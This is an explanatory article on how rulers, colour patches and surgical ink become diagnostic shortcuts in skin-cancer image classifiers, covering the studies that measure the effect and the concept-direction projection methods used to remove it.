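# Correcting ruler, patch and skin-marker artifacts in dermatology image classifiers

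## How do patches, rulers and ink come to predict a skin-cancer diagnosis?

A dermatology image classifier is a program that takes a photograph of a skin lesion and returns a diagnosis or a probability that the lesion is cancerous. Most are neural networks, and researchers train many of them on the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). *DERM12345* (2024), which describes a newer collection of the same kind, reports that the ISIC archive held more than 240,000 images in May 2024. Most of the archive's images are dermoscopic, meaning they were taken through a lit magnifying instrument that shows patterns below the surface that the naked eye misses. The classifier's usual task is to tell melanoma, a cancer that can kill but is often curable if found early, from benign lesions such as ordinary moles (nevi).

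Some of the pictures also show a coloured sticker or a ruler beside the mole, or ink drawn on the skin. These artifacts have no medical bearing on the diagnosis, but they correlate with it in the ISIC images, so a network can lower its training error by using them. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, and a model that relies on one a Clever Hans predictor, after the horse that seemed to do sums but was actually watching its questioner for cues.

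### From an image to a score

Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*, trained a fairly typical classifier built on VGG16, an older image network. They shrank each picture to 224 by 224 pixels. Convolutional layers, which respond to local patterns such as edges and blobs of colour, turn the pixels into a long list of numbers. Three further layers turn that list into two probabilities, malignant and benign, which add up to one. The team took a network that others had trained on different photographs, froze its convolutional layers and trained only the final layers on skin images. The frozen layers could presumably respond to a bright round disc from the start. Training on skin images determined how much that response counted towards malignant or benign.

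A little algebra shows how. Call the list of numbers that a layer produces for an image its activation, *a*. In the simplest case, with only the last layer in training, the probability of malignancy is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*a* + *b*)),

where *w* is a list of weights and *b* an offset. Training lowers −log *p* on malignant images and −log(1 − *p*) on benign ones. With a step size η, one step on a benign image changes *w* by −η*p a*, and one step on a malignant image changes it by +η(1 − *p*)*a*. Now suppose that all images with a sticker share some component in their activations. Each benign image with a sticker pushes the weights down along that component. If no malignant image has a sticker, almost nothing pushes them back up, and the steps die away only once such images score as safely benign.

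### The patch

The coloured patches come from one research project, the Study of Nevi in Children (SONIC), in the schools of Framingham, Massachusetts. In *Clinical and dermoscopic stability and volatility of melanocytic nevi*, Scope, Dusza and colleagues describe photographing the backs of 443 children at about age 11 and taking dermoscopy images of up to four moles on each back. Three years later they repeated this with 366 of the children. They put a colour-coded adhesive dot below each chosen mole to help them find it again at follow-up and to calibrate colour and size. Oliveria, Geller and colleagues (2004), in *The Framingham School Nevus Study*, had already used reference markers in a pilot with 52 pupils to check that colour and magnification stayed constant between pictures. The patch that later machine-learning papers call a band-aid or a colour calibration chart is most likely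 one of these dots.

The ISIC Archive dates its collection "Moles in children", which has 9,251 images, to February 2015. All the lesions are benign, based on a doctor's assessment or a lack of change between photographs rather than a biopsy. The collection is almost certainly the SONIC material, because Reimers, Penzel and colleagues, in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, found that more than 9,000 of the archive's first 10,000 images come from the SONIC study. They also report that every image with a patch of this kind among those 10,000 shows a benign mole in a child.

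Sorting the archive into benign and malignant images therefore gives a dataset where patches are much more common in the benign class. Nauta and colleagues counted patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images, about 46%, and in none of 2,506 malignant ones, so every image with a patch in their data was benign.

A patch is also correlated with other features of the picture. The SONIC dermoscopy images that Scope and colleagues describe show only the backs of children from one town, taken with one type of camera and lens. Children's moles look different from adults'. Scope's *Principles for Melanoma Diagnosis Learned From the Study of Nevi in Children* reports that at age 11, 34% of the back moles in SONIC had a globular pattern (small round clumps of pigment) and 11% a reticular one (a net of pigment lines). Among patients in their thirties, 61% of moles on the trunk are reticular and 20% globular.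 Melanoma is also rare in the first two decades of life, so youth is good medical evidence that a mole is benign. The patch is partly a proxy for youth, as well as for a particular camera.

This makes the network harder to correct. If the patch is removed, the young skin, the globular mole and the camera's colours remain, and a network could use any of them to recognise the same batch of benign pictures. It also makes it harder to show that a network uses the patch at all. Reimers and colleagues examined 23 classifier outputs, from models trained on two of ISIC's challenge sets, and tested whether each output still varied with the area of the patch among images with the same diagnosis. On at least two of three statistical tests, 22 of them did. By the same standard, 20 of the 23 varied with the patient's age. But among benign archive images, patch area is correlated with age and source, so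 an apparent dependence on one could be a dependence on another. Separating them requires an experiment that adds or erases the patch and leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

### Rulers and ink

Rulers, by contrast, appear because doctors often lay one next to a lesion they have judged cancerous, to show its size, as Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020) explain in *Interpretations are Useful*. In their "very rough cursory count", 13% of the malignant and 5% of the benign images they downloaded contained some sort of measure. Taken at face value, these rates mean that about 23% of the images with a ruler were malignant, compared with 11% of all images. A ruler is therefore much weaker evidence about the diagnosis than a patch, but their networks still learned to use it.

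Doctors add a ruler to the photo after they suspect cancer, so a network that relies on the ruler is partly reproducing the doctor's judgment. This greatly improves its score on archive images, which doctors have already examined, but is little help to a doctor who wants a second opinion.

Ink probably comes to predict the diagnosis in a similar way. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, describe surgical markings that clinicians draw in red, blue, purple, green or black to outline areas of interest. Clinicians mark the lesions that worry them, so ink is probably more common in images of melanoma.

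It does, but only just. Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022), in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, calculated the correlation between each artifact and a diagnosis of melanoma, on a scale where 0 means no relation and a positive value means that the artifact goes with melanoma. They worked with ISIC 2019, the training set of that year's ISIC challenge, after taking out the images of other skin cancers. In an ordinary random split, the figures for the training and test parts were:

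| Artifact | Training part | Test part |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler | +0.142 | +0.162 |
| Skin marker (ink) | +0.023 | +0.030 |
| Coloured patch | −0.138 | −0.149 |
| Dark corners | +0.119 | +0.135 |
| Hair | −0.104 | −0.112 |

The team trained a separate classifier for each artifact on a smaller annotated set and used it to label the remaining images, so the values reflect any errors those classifiers made. Dark corners and hair predict the diagnosis nearly as strongly as patches and rulers do, so a network that no longer relied on patches and rulers would still have other shortcuts available.

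These correlations look small, but an artifact can have a low correlation with the diagnosis and still matter. The same formula gives about −0.30 for the patch counts of Nauta and colleagues, although every image with a patch in their data is benign. The coefficient stays low because more than half of the benign images have no patch either. A correlation is calculated over all images, while a shortcut affects a network's predictions only on images that contain the artifact. For something as rare as ink, the correlation is bound to be low almost regardless of what a network does when ink appears.

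Wegley and colleagues surveyed defects in the 25,331 images of ISIC 2019. They found ink in 621 images (2.5%), ruler marks in 3,445 (14%) and vignetting, the dark corners or ring left by the lens, in 9,187 (36%). People identified ink and vignetting by eye, while a segmentation network marked rulers and annotators corrected its output where needed. The survey did not count patches or break the results down by diagnosis, so it does not show how well rulers or ink predict melanoma. Its 14% for rulers is higher than even the share Rieger and colleagues found among malignant images in their rough count. Either that count missed many rulers or the two image sets differ considerably, and quite possibly both.

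### What a patch alone can score

Suppose a classifier ignores the lesion and calls every image malignant unless it contains a patch. It does rather well by Nauta and colleagues' counts, and this example introduces the measures researchers use.

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the classifier calls cancer, here 2,506 out of 2,506, or 1.0. Specificity is the share of benign lesions that it calls benign, here 8,973 out of 19,298, or 0.465. For a real network, both depend on the decision threshold, the probability above which the user treats a lesion as malignant. Nauta and colleagues set theirs at 0.4 rather than 0.5 to catch more cancers, though this also produces more false alarms.

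AUC avoids the choice of a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant image scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half, so that 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Give each image a score of 1 if it has no patch and 0 if it has one. A malignant image always scores 1. A benign image scores 0 with probability 0.465, and then the malignant image wins; otherwise they tie. So

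AUC = 0.465 + 0.5 × 0.535 ≈ 0.73,

without a single look at the lesion. The same sum for rulers, using the 13% and 5% above, gives only 0.54.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cancer calls that are correct) and sensitivity, or 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity). The patch rule labels 12,831 images malignant, 2,506 of them correctly, so its precision is 0.195 and its F1 for the malignant class is about 0.33. With several classes, researchers usually compute F1 for each and average the results.

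Ordinary testing does not reveal this shortcut. Researchers commonly split one dataset at random into training and test images, so patches appear on benign moles in both sets, and relying on them raises the test score. The shortcut does harm when a patch appears next to a melanoma, which never happens in that data but could easily happen in a clinic.

### The image sets

Experiments on this problem draw on the same archive but not on the same images.

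| Image set | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Archive download, Nauta and colleagues | 21,804 | benign, malignant |
| Archive download, Rieger and colleagues | 21,654 | benign, malignant |
| ISIC 2019 | 25,331 | eight diagnoses |
| ISIC 2019 as used by Bissoto and colleagues | 20,602 | melanoma, benign |
| ISIC 2017 | 2,000 | three diagnoses |
| ISIC 2020 | 33,126 | benign, malignant |

ISIC 2019 combines three earlier collections. Its eight diagnoses are melanoma, ordinary mole, two other skin cancers (basal cell and squamous cell carcinoma), actinic keratosis, benign keratosis, dermatofibroma and vascular lesion. Reimers and colleagues note that both ISIC 2017 and ISIC 2019 include SONIC-type images with patches. Some later experiments combine ISIC 2017 with ISIC 2020. According to ISIC, tissue examination confirmed every malignant diagnosis in ISIC 2020, while some benign diagnoses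 rest on expert agreement or follow-up.

Scores from different image sets are not comparable, even when they use the same measure. Changing the mix of benign images alone can change a score substantially. At the same threshold, the uncorrected network of Nauta and colleagues had a specificity of 0.750 on the full test set and 0.537 when they left out the images with patches. Sensitivity was 0.902 both times because no malignant image had a patch. Using the same method doesn't guarantee comparable scores either. Nauta and colleagues took their method and much of their code from Rieger and colleagues, downloaded their own copy of the archive, and got an AUC of 0.89 and an F1 of 0.49, compared with 0.93 and 0.56 in the earlier paper.

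F1 also depends on the proportion of cancers. If the archive held equal numbers of malignant and benign images, the patch rule would keep its sensitivity, specificity and AUC of 0.73, but its F1 would rise from 0.33 to about 0.79. With eight classes, the average F1 also depends on how the network handles rare diagnoses unrelated to melanoma. A corrected network's score is therefore meaningful only when compared with that of an uncorrected network that had the same training images and the same test.

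## How much do these artifacts change a classifier's answer?

The most direct test is to give a trained network two images of the same lesion, one with the artifact and one without. Since the diagnosis is also the same, any change in the score comes from the artifact or from editing the image. Researchers have run this test for ink, rulers and patches, though on different networks.

### Ink

Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a network that had European approval as a medical device. The network scored 130 lesions (107 moles and 23 melanomas), first without ink and then with gentian violet, the purple dye in surgical skin markers. The team then cropped the pictures to the lesion, which removed the ink, and the network scored them a third time.

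| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 0.957 | 0.841 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 1.000 | 0.458 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.993 |

The network called 90 of the 107 moles benign without ink and 49 with it, so the ink alone added 41 false alarms. Sensitivity rose because the network caught all 23 melanomas with ink instead of 22, a difference too small to mean much.

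AUC fell far less than specificity, and the formula for *p* in the previous section suggests why. If ink adds the same amount to *w*·*a* + *b* for every image, all the scores rise but their order stays the same. AUC depends only on the order, so it doesn't change, but specificity falls because many moles now score above a fixed threshold. The small drop in AUC to 0.922 means that the increase differed somewhat between lesions. But every image in that set had ink. In a clinic where only some images do, a mole with ink can score higher than a melanoma without it, and the AUC could fall further.

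The classifier did better on the cropped images, where it called 104 of 107 moles benign, than on the images that never had ink. So cropping must have done more than remove the dye. It also removed whatever else surrounded the lesion and made the lesion larger in the frame, and this experiment can't separate those effects.

### Rulers

Winkler and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of rulers with the same design in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, again using 107 moles and 23 melanomas. They made seven versions of the image set, with digitally superimposed scale bars from different manufacturers or with no bar. The network was Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial product trained on more than 150,000 images. The bars made it less accurate, mostly by causing more false alarms.

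A digital overlay leaves every other pixel unchanged, which photographing a lesion twice cannot guarantee, but a crisp printed scale differs somewhat from a paper ruler lying on skin. Nauta and colleagues provide a little evidence on real ruler marks. To check their editing method, they painted artificial skin over random areas of their test images. In a few cases the painted area happened to cover ruler marks, and the predicted probability of malignancy dropped by 0.2 or more. This agrees with the commercial network's behaviour, but it rests on only those few images, which were found among the outliers.

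### Patches

Nauta and colleagues tested their VGG16 network by adding patches to some images and removing them from others. To add patches, they cut them out of benign images and pasted them into malignant ones. They discarded the images in which the patch covered part of the lesion, which left 361 of the 492 malignant test images. To remove patches, they masked them in benign test images, widened each mask slightly so that no coloured rim remained, and used a second network to fill the hole with plausible skin, a technique called inpainting.

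They then compared the probability of the correct class before and after the edit. Their main measure is the mean absolute deviation,

MAD = (1/*N*) Σ |*p*(edited image) − *p*(original image)|,

where *N* is the number of images. Since this ignores the direction of the change, they also counted how many images moved toward the wrong class and how many crossed the decision threshold of 0.4.

Pasting in a patch changed the predicted probability by 0.462 on average, and in 98.9% of the malignant images the change was toward benign. Sensitivity fell from 0.886 to 0.191, or from about 320 of the 361 cancers caught to about 69, so 69.5% of all the malignant images flipped to benign. The paper at one point gives 69.5% as the share of initially correct images that flipped, but that share is about 78%.

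To test whether the pasted patch had this effect by hiding useful skin, the team inpainted the same area instead, and the large drops did not appear. However, a network retrained on images without patches, which could not have learned that patches mean benign, still flipped on 33.5% of the malignant images. Part of the effect may therefore be a reaction to an unfamiliar bright object, and the 69.5% probably overstates the learned shortcut.

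Removing patches had a smaller effect. The probability of malignancy rose in 99.7% of the benign images, by 0.268 on average, and 21.1% crossed the threshold for malignancy, which lowered specificity on these images from 0.999 to 0.788. The inpainting itself is unlikely to be the cause, because inpainting random areas of patch-free images shifted the scores slightly toward benign.

The patch could matter as much in benign images as in malignant ones and still produce the gap between 69.5% and 21.1%, because the benign images with patches started with *p* very close to zero. Suppose that a patch lowers *w*·*a* + *b* by 3. Adding it to a malignant image takes *p* from 0.70 to about 0.10, well below the threshold. Removing it from a benign image that starts at 0.01 raises *p* only to about 0.17, which still counts as benign.

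Even after the patches were removed, specificity was 0.788, much higher than the 0.537 on benign images that never had a patch. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches tend to occur beside moles that are easier to recognise as benign. This fits what we know of the SONIC children, since removing the patch would still leave visible signs of their age, their moles and the camera used.

### Which errors, and how often?

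Ink and rulers make a network more likely to raise false alarms, which can lead to unnecessary excisions. Patches make it more likely to miss cancers, and a missed melanoma can spread, so for a single picture the patch is the most dangerous of the three.

But patches can do direct harm only in clinics whose images contain them. *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bolelli, Lumetti et al., 2025) describes 25,849 dermoscopy images that the University Hospital of Modena collected between 2003 and 2019. About 7% contain a ruler, 1.9% contain ink, and none contains a patch. In a hospital like this, the patch shortcut would directly cause few if any missed cancers. Its main harm would be to make a network look better on ISIC images than it is.

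If 19 of 1,000 moles are inked and the error rates measured by Winkler and colleagues apply, the network would raise about 10 false alarms on the inked moles, instead of 3 without ink, in addition to about 156 on the rest. The overall effect is small because ink is rare. But in a clinic that marks every lesion before photographing it, the network would raise false alarms on more than half of the moles.

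### What networks learn when the lesion is hidden

A different kind of experiment asks how much a network can learn from everything except the lesion. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, used 2,594 images from the 2018 ISIC challenge and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. They removed the medical information in steps:

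- They blacked out the lesion but left its outline.
- They covered the outline too, with a black rectangle around the lesion.
- They enlarged the rectangle to at least 250 by 250 pixels in a 299 by 299 image, about 70% of the picture, so that it no longer gave away the size of most lesions.

At each step they trained a new network on the altered images and tested it on images altered in the same way. AUC fell as they removed more, but stayed well above chance even at the last step. Bolelli and colleagues quote AUCs of 0.774 with the rectangle and 0.712 with 70% of the picture covered. A network that saw only blank images scored 0.50, which is chance level.

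Bissoto and colleagues found it shocking that these scores beat the AUC of 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists had reached on 100 ISIC images. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the doctors judged different pictures and had not trained on thousands of labelled examples from the same collection. The Atlas images also seem to be much easier to classify, since the scores from a standard seven-point checklist that come with them reach an AUC of 0.917.

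Bissoto and colleagues suspected that artifacts such as rulers and ink explained the result, but they did not test any of them separately. The networks also stayed above chance when trained on ISIC and tested on the Atlas. The team took this as a sign that the two collections may share a bias, but the networks could also have found something more general about pictures of melanoma.

Bolelli and colleagues propose that the general cue is lesion size. A black rectangle drawn around a lesion shows how large the lesion is, and melanomas tend to fill more of the frame. They tested this without using a neural network for the diagnosis, by treating the share of the image that the lesion covers as the probability of melanoma. This gave an AUC of 0.72 on 10,426 test images from ISIC 2019 and ISIC 2020 combined, and using the rectangle's area instead gave the same AUC. Size could therefore account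 for most of the networks' performance with the plain rectangle.

The rectangle's area accounts for less of the result when 70% of the image is covered. The size rule reached only 0.62, compared with the network's 0.712. The difference of 0.09 is only suggestive because the figures come from different image sets, but something other than area may well have helped the network. The rectangle's position might have contributed, since part of the rectangle falls outside the picture when a lesion is near the edge. Rulers and ink in the remaining border might also have contributed.

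A lesion's size in the frame is also debatable as a medical feature. Diameter is one, but dermoscopy images differ in magnification and most give no scale. Bolelli and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that melanomas may fill the frame partly because a large, irregular lesion is hard to fit into one picture. A network that used this cue would rely partly on how the doctor took the photograph.

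Another of their experiments supports their case better. They rescaled the images so that every lesion covered 80% of the picture, which usually meant cropping away the surroundings. One architecture had an AUC of 0.967 when trained and tested on the original images and 0.972 on the rescaled ones. A second architecture went from 0.957 to 0.955. Networks therefore don't need much of the surrounding skin, or the artifacts on it, to score well on ISIC images.

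Yet an ordinary network trained on whole images may still use the artifacts. Both teams trained new networks on altered images, so they measured what a network can learn from the part that remains, not what it uses when given the whole image. The Modena team's objection is a good reason not to treat the hidden-lesion results as proof of artifact shortcuts. It does not affect the tests with ink, scale bars and patches, where the network was already trained and only the artifact changed. Bolelli and colleagues ran no such test, and they say they cannot rule out biases in the ISIC data.

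### Statistical tests on ordinary networks

Reimers and colleagues examined networks trained on ordinary images. As the previous section reported, 22 of their 23 classifier outputs varied with patch area on at least two of three tests. One test checks for a linear relation between patch area and the score after subtracting the average for each diagnosis. Another checks whether a decision tree predicts the score better from patch area and diagnosis together than from diagnosis alone. The third can detect curved relations.

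To see how often this procedure gives false positives, they tested it on four features that should be irrelevant, such as the lesion's orientation. Only 2 of 92 checks were positive. Both involved the image's archive number, in a group of networks trained on ISIC 2019. Even these may not be errors, because images from the same source have consecutive numbers, so the number is a clue to where an image came from.

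The evidence on patches is strongest for melanoma. All ten outputs that estimated melanoma varied with patch area on all three tests. Nine of these, from networks trained on ISIC 2017, also varied with the asymmetry and border of the lesion, which dermatologists use too. This fits the view from Modena that networks learn real medical features, but it shows that a network that learns them can still use a patch. The tests show whether an output varies with a feature, but they don't measure how many diagnoses would change. Reimers and colleagues did not apply them to ink or rulers.

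### Purple dots and a general-purpose model

All the networks so far were built to classify images. Multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in text, can give a diagnosis without being trained as image classifiers. Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in one of them, the small open model OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*.

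They began by searching a list of concepts based on 20,000 common English words. A separate model rated how well each word matched each skin photograph. From these ratings, the team estimated a concept activation vector (CAV) for each word, a direction in the classifier's activations that stands for the concept. They then calculated how much a small step in that direction would raise the probability of "malignant". "Tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin) ranked near the top. The photographs that best matched these directions mostly showed blue or purple ink.

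This led the team to draw four purple dots at random places on AI-generated close-ups of healthy skin, both light and dark. With no example cases in the prompt, the dots made a "malignant" answer more probable on both skin tones. When the prompt included 16 photographs with their diagnoses, the effect persisted on dark skin but disappeared on light skin. The effect of ink on such a model can therefore depend on the prompt and the patient's skin colour.

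Janizek and colleagues used pictures of synthetic skin with synthetic dots and no lesion. They measured a change in the log-probability of a word, so their result can't be converted into a number of false alarms like the one for real ink, though the effect was in the same direction.

### Can an audit find the shortcut without editing images?

Editing images one artifact at a time is slow and works only for artifacts that someone has thought of and can paste or erase. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit that needs only a trained network and a few hundred images with labels for each artifact. The audit estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations is associated with each artifact and how much with the diagnosis.

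The effects of artifacts and diagnoses are hard to separate because the two are correlated. If rulers are common beside melanomas, activations that respond only to melanoma will also differ between images with and without a ruler. ICON first finds combinations of labels that vary together with combinations of activations. Within each combination, it then attributes to the most strongly weighted label all the variation that label can explain, and to the weaker labels only what is left. It reports any variation that no label explains separately.

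Rane and colleagues tested ICON on networks whose shortcuts they knew. They removed 795 images that already showed a microscope lens from ISIC 2019, then trained ten VGG-16 networks on the rest, with an artificial lens pasted into 0 to 90% of the melanoma images, depending on the network. Across these networks, the lens's share of ICON's total score at the output layer rose from about 0 to 43%. The score divides importance among the 18 labels they supplied, so this does not mean that the lens decided 43% of the diagnoses.

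They also ran the audit on the network trained without images of the lens, using test images in which the lens was increasingly correlated with melanoma. ICON's estimate for the lens in the last two layers was always below 1%. A linear probe, which measures how well the activations predict the artifact, gave estimates of up to 12%. In a similar test with an artificial timestamp, absent from all the training images, ICON's estimate again stayed below 1%. One common way of scoring CAVs gave about 9%, and another ranged from 0.5% to 11%.

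The lens and the timestamp were both synthetic. The labels also included real patches and rulers, but nobody added or removed these, so the experiment does not show how accurately ICON measures reliance on them. The labels may also be incomplete. Rane and colleagues list 260 images with a ruler, but Wegley and colleagues found ruler marks in 3,445 images of the same collection.

The false positives matter when correcting a network with a CAV, because the network's activations can contain a clear direction for an artifact that has no influence on its diagnoses. Finding the direction is therefore not enough to show that there is a shortcut to remove.

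## What does projecting out an artifact direction do, and what does it damage?

If an audit shows that a network relies on an artifact, the network can be retrained on better images. It takes less work to keep the network's weights and change its activations at one layer, so that later layers receive nearly the same values whether or not the image contains the artifact. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method of this kind, Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC). It removes the part of each activation that lies along a CAV for the artifact, so it can only work as well as that CAV represents the artifact.

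### Estimating the direction

Researchers estimate a CAV in three steps. First, they choose a layer and collect two sets of images, one with the artifact and one without. Second, they run both sets through the network and record the activations at that layer. If the layer produces *m* numbers per image, each image becomes a point in *m*-dimensional space, and the two sets form two clouds of points. Third, they compute one direction from the two clouds and scale it to length 1.

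There are two common ways to do the last step. The older way is to train a linear classifier to tell the clouds apart and use its weights as the CAV. The classifier is usually a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the flat boundary with the widest margin between the clouds. Its weights form a vector perpendicular to that boundary.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed the pattern CAV instead. This is the direction that best explains how the activations change with the artifact label. When the label is just yes or no, it reduces to a difference of two means:

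*v* ∝ mean activation with the artifact − mean activation without it.

*From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) points out that the direction that best separates two groups does not always lead from one group to the other, so the two methods can give different answers.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers. A patch raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the true patch direction is (1, 0). Brighter skin raises both numbers together. Brightness contributes a variance of 0.5 to each number, and noise that is independent for each contributes another 0.1.

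A classifier that used only the first number would often mistake bright skin for a patch. Subtracting part of the second number, which varies with brightness, reduces these errors. The best weights are proportional to (1, −0.83), so the second number gets a large weight even though a patch never changes it. These weights point about 40° away from the true direction, with a cosine of 0.77. With enough images, the difference of means recovers the true direction, (1, 0), because brightness averages out to the same value in both groups.

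In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues prove that logistic regression and SVMs tend to prefer the tilted direction in examples like this. They also show that logistic regression is sensitive to the units of the activations. Suppose a patch raises both numbers by 1 and the best weights are (1, 1). Multiplying the first number by 10 in every image changes the patch's effect to (10, 1) and the best weights to (0.1, 1), so the cosine between them falls from 1 to 0.2. Putting all the numbers on a common scale before training helps, but pattern CAVs still performed better in their tests.

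A pattern CAV can pick up features that are correlated with the artifact. Averaging removes brightness, for example, only if brightness is unrelated to the patch. In ISIC, the patch is associated with children's moles and one type of camera, so the difference between the means for images with and without patches reflects those as well. Pasting the artifact into clean images should avoid this, because both sets then show the same lesions.

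### How close are the CAVs to the real effect?

Researchers can also check a CAV by pasting the artifact into an image, recording how the activation changes, and calculating the cosine between this change and the CAV. A cosine of 1 means the CAV points in the same direction as the change, and 0 means it captures none of the artifact's effect on that image.

Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, did this for coloured patches and ink on ISIC 2019. They cut the artifacts out of real images with a soft-edged mask and blended them into 1,000 clean images per artifact. They then estimated one set of CAVs from these pairs and another from images that naturally contain the artifact. Besides VGG16, they used two other common image networks, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0. The average cosines were:

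| Network | Images behind the CAV | Patch, pattern | Patch, SVM | Ink, pattern | Ink, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | pasted pairs | 0.588 | 0.132 | 0.608 | 0.128 |
| VGG16 | natural | 0.482 | 0.235 | 0.443 | 0.121 |
| ResNet-18 | pasted pairs | 0.406 | 0.215 | 0.406 | 0.166 |
| ResNet-18 | natural | 0.166 | 0.156 | 0.193 | 0.089 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | pasted pairs | 0.454 | 0.054 | 0.440 | 0.088 |
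| EfficientNet-B0 | natural | −0.077 | 0.080 | −0.012 | 0.056 |

Pattern CAVs did better in almost every case. The exception was EfficientNet-B0 with natural images, where neither kind of CAV aligned well with the change in the network caused by adding a patch or ink. The comparison puts natural images at a slight disadvantage because it uses pasted artifacts, and a blended patch may not affect a network quite like a real sticker. Even so, a CAV whose cosine with that change is about zero is a poor basis for a correction.

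Dreyer and colleagues report much higher figures for VGG-16, with cosines above 0.9 for pattern CAVs and below 0.6 for CAVs from linear classifiers. These results include ISIC 2019, but they are for a different artifact, a barely visible message hidden in the least significant bits of the pixels. The measure is also different. It compares the CAV with the average change over all images, so differences between individual images cancel out. The cosines between the CAV and each image's own change were generally lower.

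A CAV can also detect an artifact accurately but point in the wrong direction, so high detection accuracy is no evidence that projecting out that direction will remove the artifact. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019 and trained a VGG16 network on the modified dataset. At all 13 convolutional layers, the pattern CAV was closer to the timestamp's true effect, while the SVM was better at distinguishing images with and without a timestamp.

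### The projection

Let *a* be the activation of an image, *v* the CAV scaled to length 1, and *z* the mean activation of clean images. P-ClArC replaces *a* with

*a*′ = *a* − *v* *v*ᵀ(*a* − *z*).

The term *a* − *z* is the difference between this image and the average clean one. Multiplying it by *v*ᵀ gives the size of that difference along *v*, and the rule subtracts that amount of *v*. Every image then has the same component along *v* as the average clean image, so later layers can no longer use that component to distinguish images. Everything perpendicular to *v* stays the same.

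The projection requires no training. If the next step in the network is a linear score *w*·*a* + *b*, the projection has the same effect as replacing *w* with *w* − (*w*·*v*)*v* and adding (*w*·*v*)(*v*·*z*) to *b*. This removes the component of the weights along *v* and adds a constant that keeps the average score of clean images unchanged.

Projecting out the artifact direction *v* is harmless only if everything else the network represents is perpendicular to *v*, which Anders and colleagues themselves call a strong assumption. If it holds, clean images all have about the same component along *v*, so the projection hardly changes them.

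To remove several artifacts at once, Bareeva and colleagues put the CAVs side by side as the columns of a matrix *V* and use

*a*′ = *a* − *V*(*V*ᵀ*V*)⁻¹*V*ᵀ(*a* − *z*),

where *z* is now the mean over images with none of the artifacts. This gives the point closest to *a* that doesn't differ from *z* along any of the CAVs. The inverse in the middle is there because CAVs can overlap. Suppose two of them have a cosine of 0.5, and an activation differs from *z* by exactly *v*₁. Subtracting each component separately would remove *v*₁ and then another 0.5*v*₂, which leaves the activation at −0.5*v*₂ from *z*. The joint formula removes the difference exactly.

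The cosines in the table above show how much of an artifact's effect a projection can remove. If the change caused by a patch has a cosine of *c* with *v*, the part that survives has √(1 − *c*²) of the original length. For VGG16 and the best CAV for patches, *c* is 0.588 and about 81% survives. With an SVM trained on natural images, *c* is 0.235 and about 97% survives. These percentages are approximate because *c* is an average over images. The effect on the diagnosis depends on how strongly the later layers respond to the surviving part, which can't be determined from its length alone. But a projection that leaves most of the change in place can't be expected to remove most of the shortcut.

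### What the lesion loses

The same arithmetic applies to medical features. Let *z* be the origin and *v* = (1, 0). Suppose the diagnosis depends on a linear score *u*·*a*, where *u* is a lesion direction of length 1, and a suspicious lesion produces the activation *a* = 2*u*. Before correction, the lesion contributes 2 to the score.

If *u* = (0, 1), it is perpendicular to *v*. The activation (0, 2) has no component along *v*, so the projection doesn't change it and the contribution stays at 2.

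If *u* = (0.5, 0.866), its cosine with *v* is 0.5. The activation is (1, 1.732), and the projection turns it into (0, 1.732). The lesion's contribution to the score is now 0.866 × 1.732 = 1.5, a quarter less than before the projection.

In general, projecting out the artifact direction removes a share of a feature's squared length equal to the squared cosine between the feature and artifact directions. The loss is 1% at a cosine of 0.1 and 81% at 0.9. It is the same when the cosine is negative, meaning that the feature points away from the artifact direction.

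Projecting out several directions can do much more damage than projecting out one. When the artifact directions are perpendicular to each other, the losses add up, so projecting out three directions that each have a cosine of 0.5 with *u* would remove three quarters of *u*'s contribution.

A real network has nonlinear layers after the projection, so the loss may not follow this formula. Those layers were trained on the original activations, and the projection may give them combinations of values that never occurred in training.

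### The first test on ISIC 2019

Anders and colleagues applied P-ClArC to the coloured patches, using a VGG-16 network that was 82.15% accurate on a held-out tenth of ISIC 2019. They estimated the CAV with an SVM and tried the method at the input layer (layer 0), layer 4 and layer 10.

To simulate a patch, they "poisoned" every image by adding the CAV to its activations. They then applied the projection and compared the network's average probabilities for the true diagnosis and for "ordinary mole", the diagnosis associated with patches. The figures below are for images before poisoning, after poisoning, and after poisoning and projection.

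| Layer | Probability of the true diagnosis | Probability of "mole" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 → 0.38 → 0.83 | 0.51 → 0.00 → 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.97 → 0.30 → 0.96 | 0.51 → 0.94 → 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.97 → 0.11 → 0.96 | 0.51 → 0.94 → 0.52 |

At layers 4 and 10, moving along the CAV made the network much more likely to call a lesion a mole, as a patch would. At the input layer, it lowered both probabilities, so the CAV there was probably not a patch direction.

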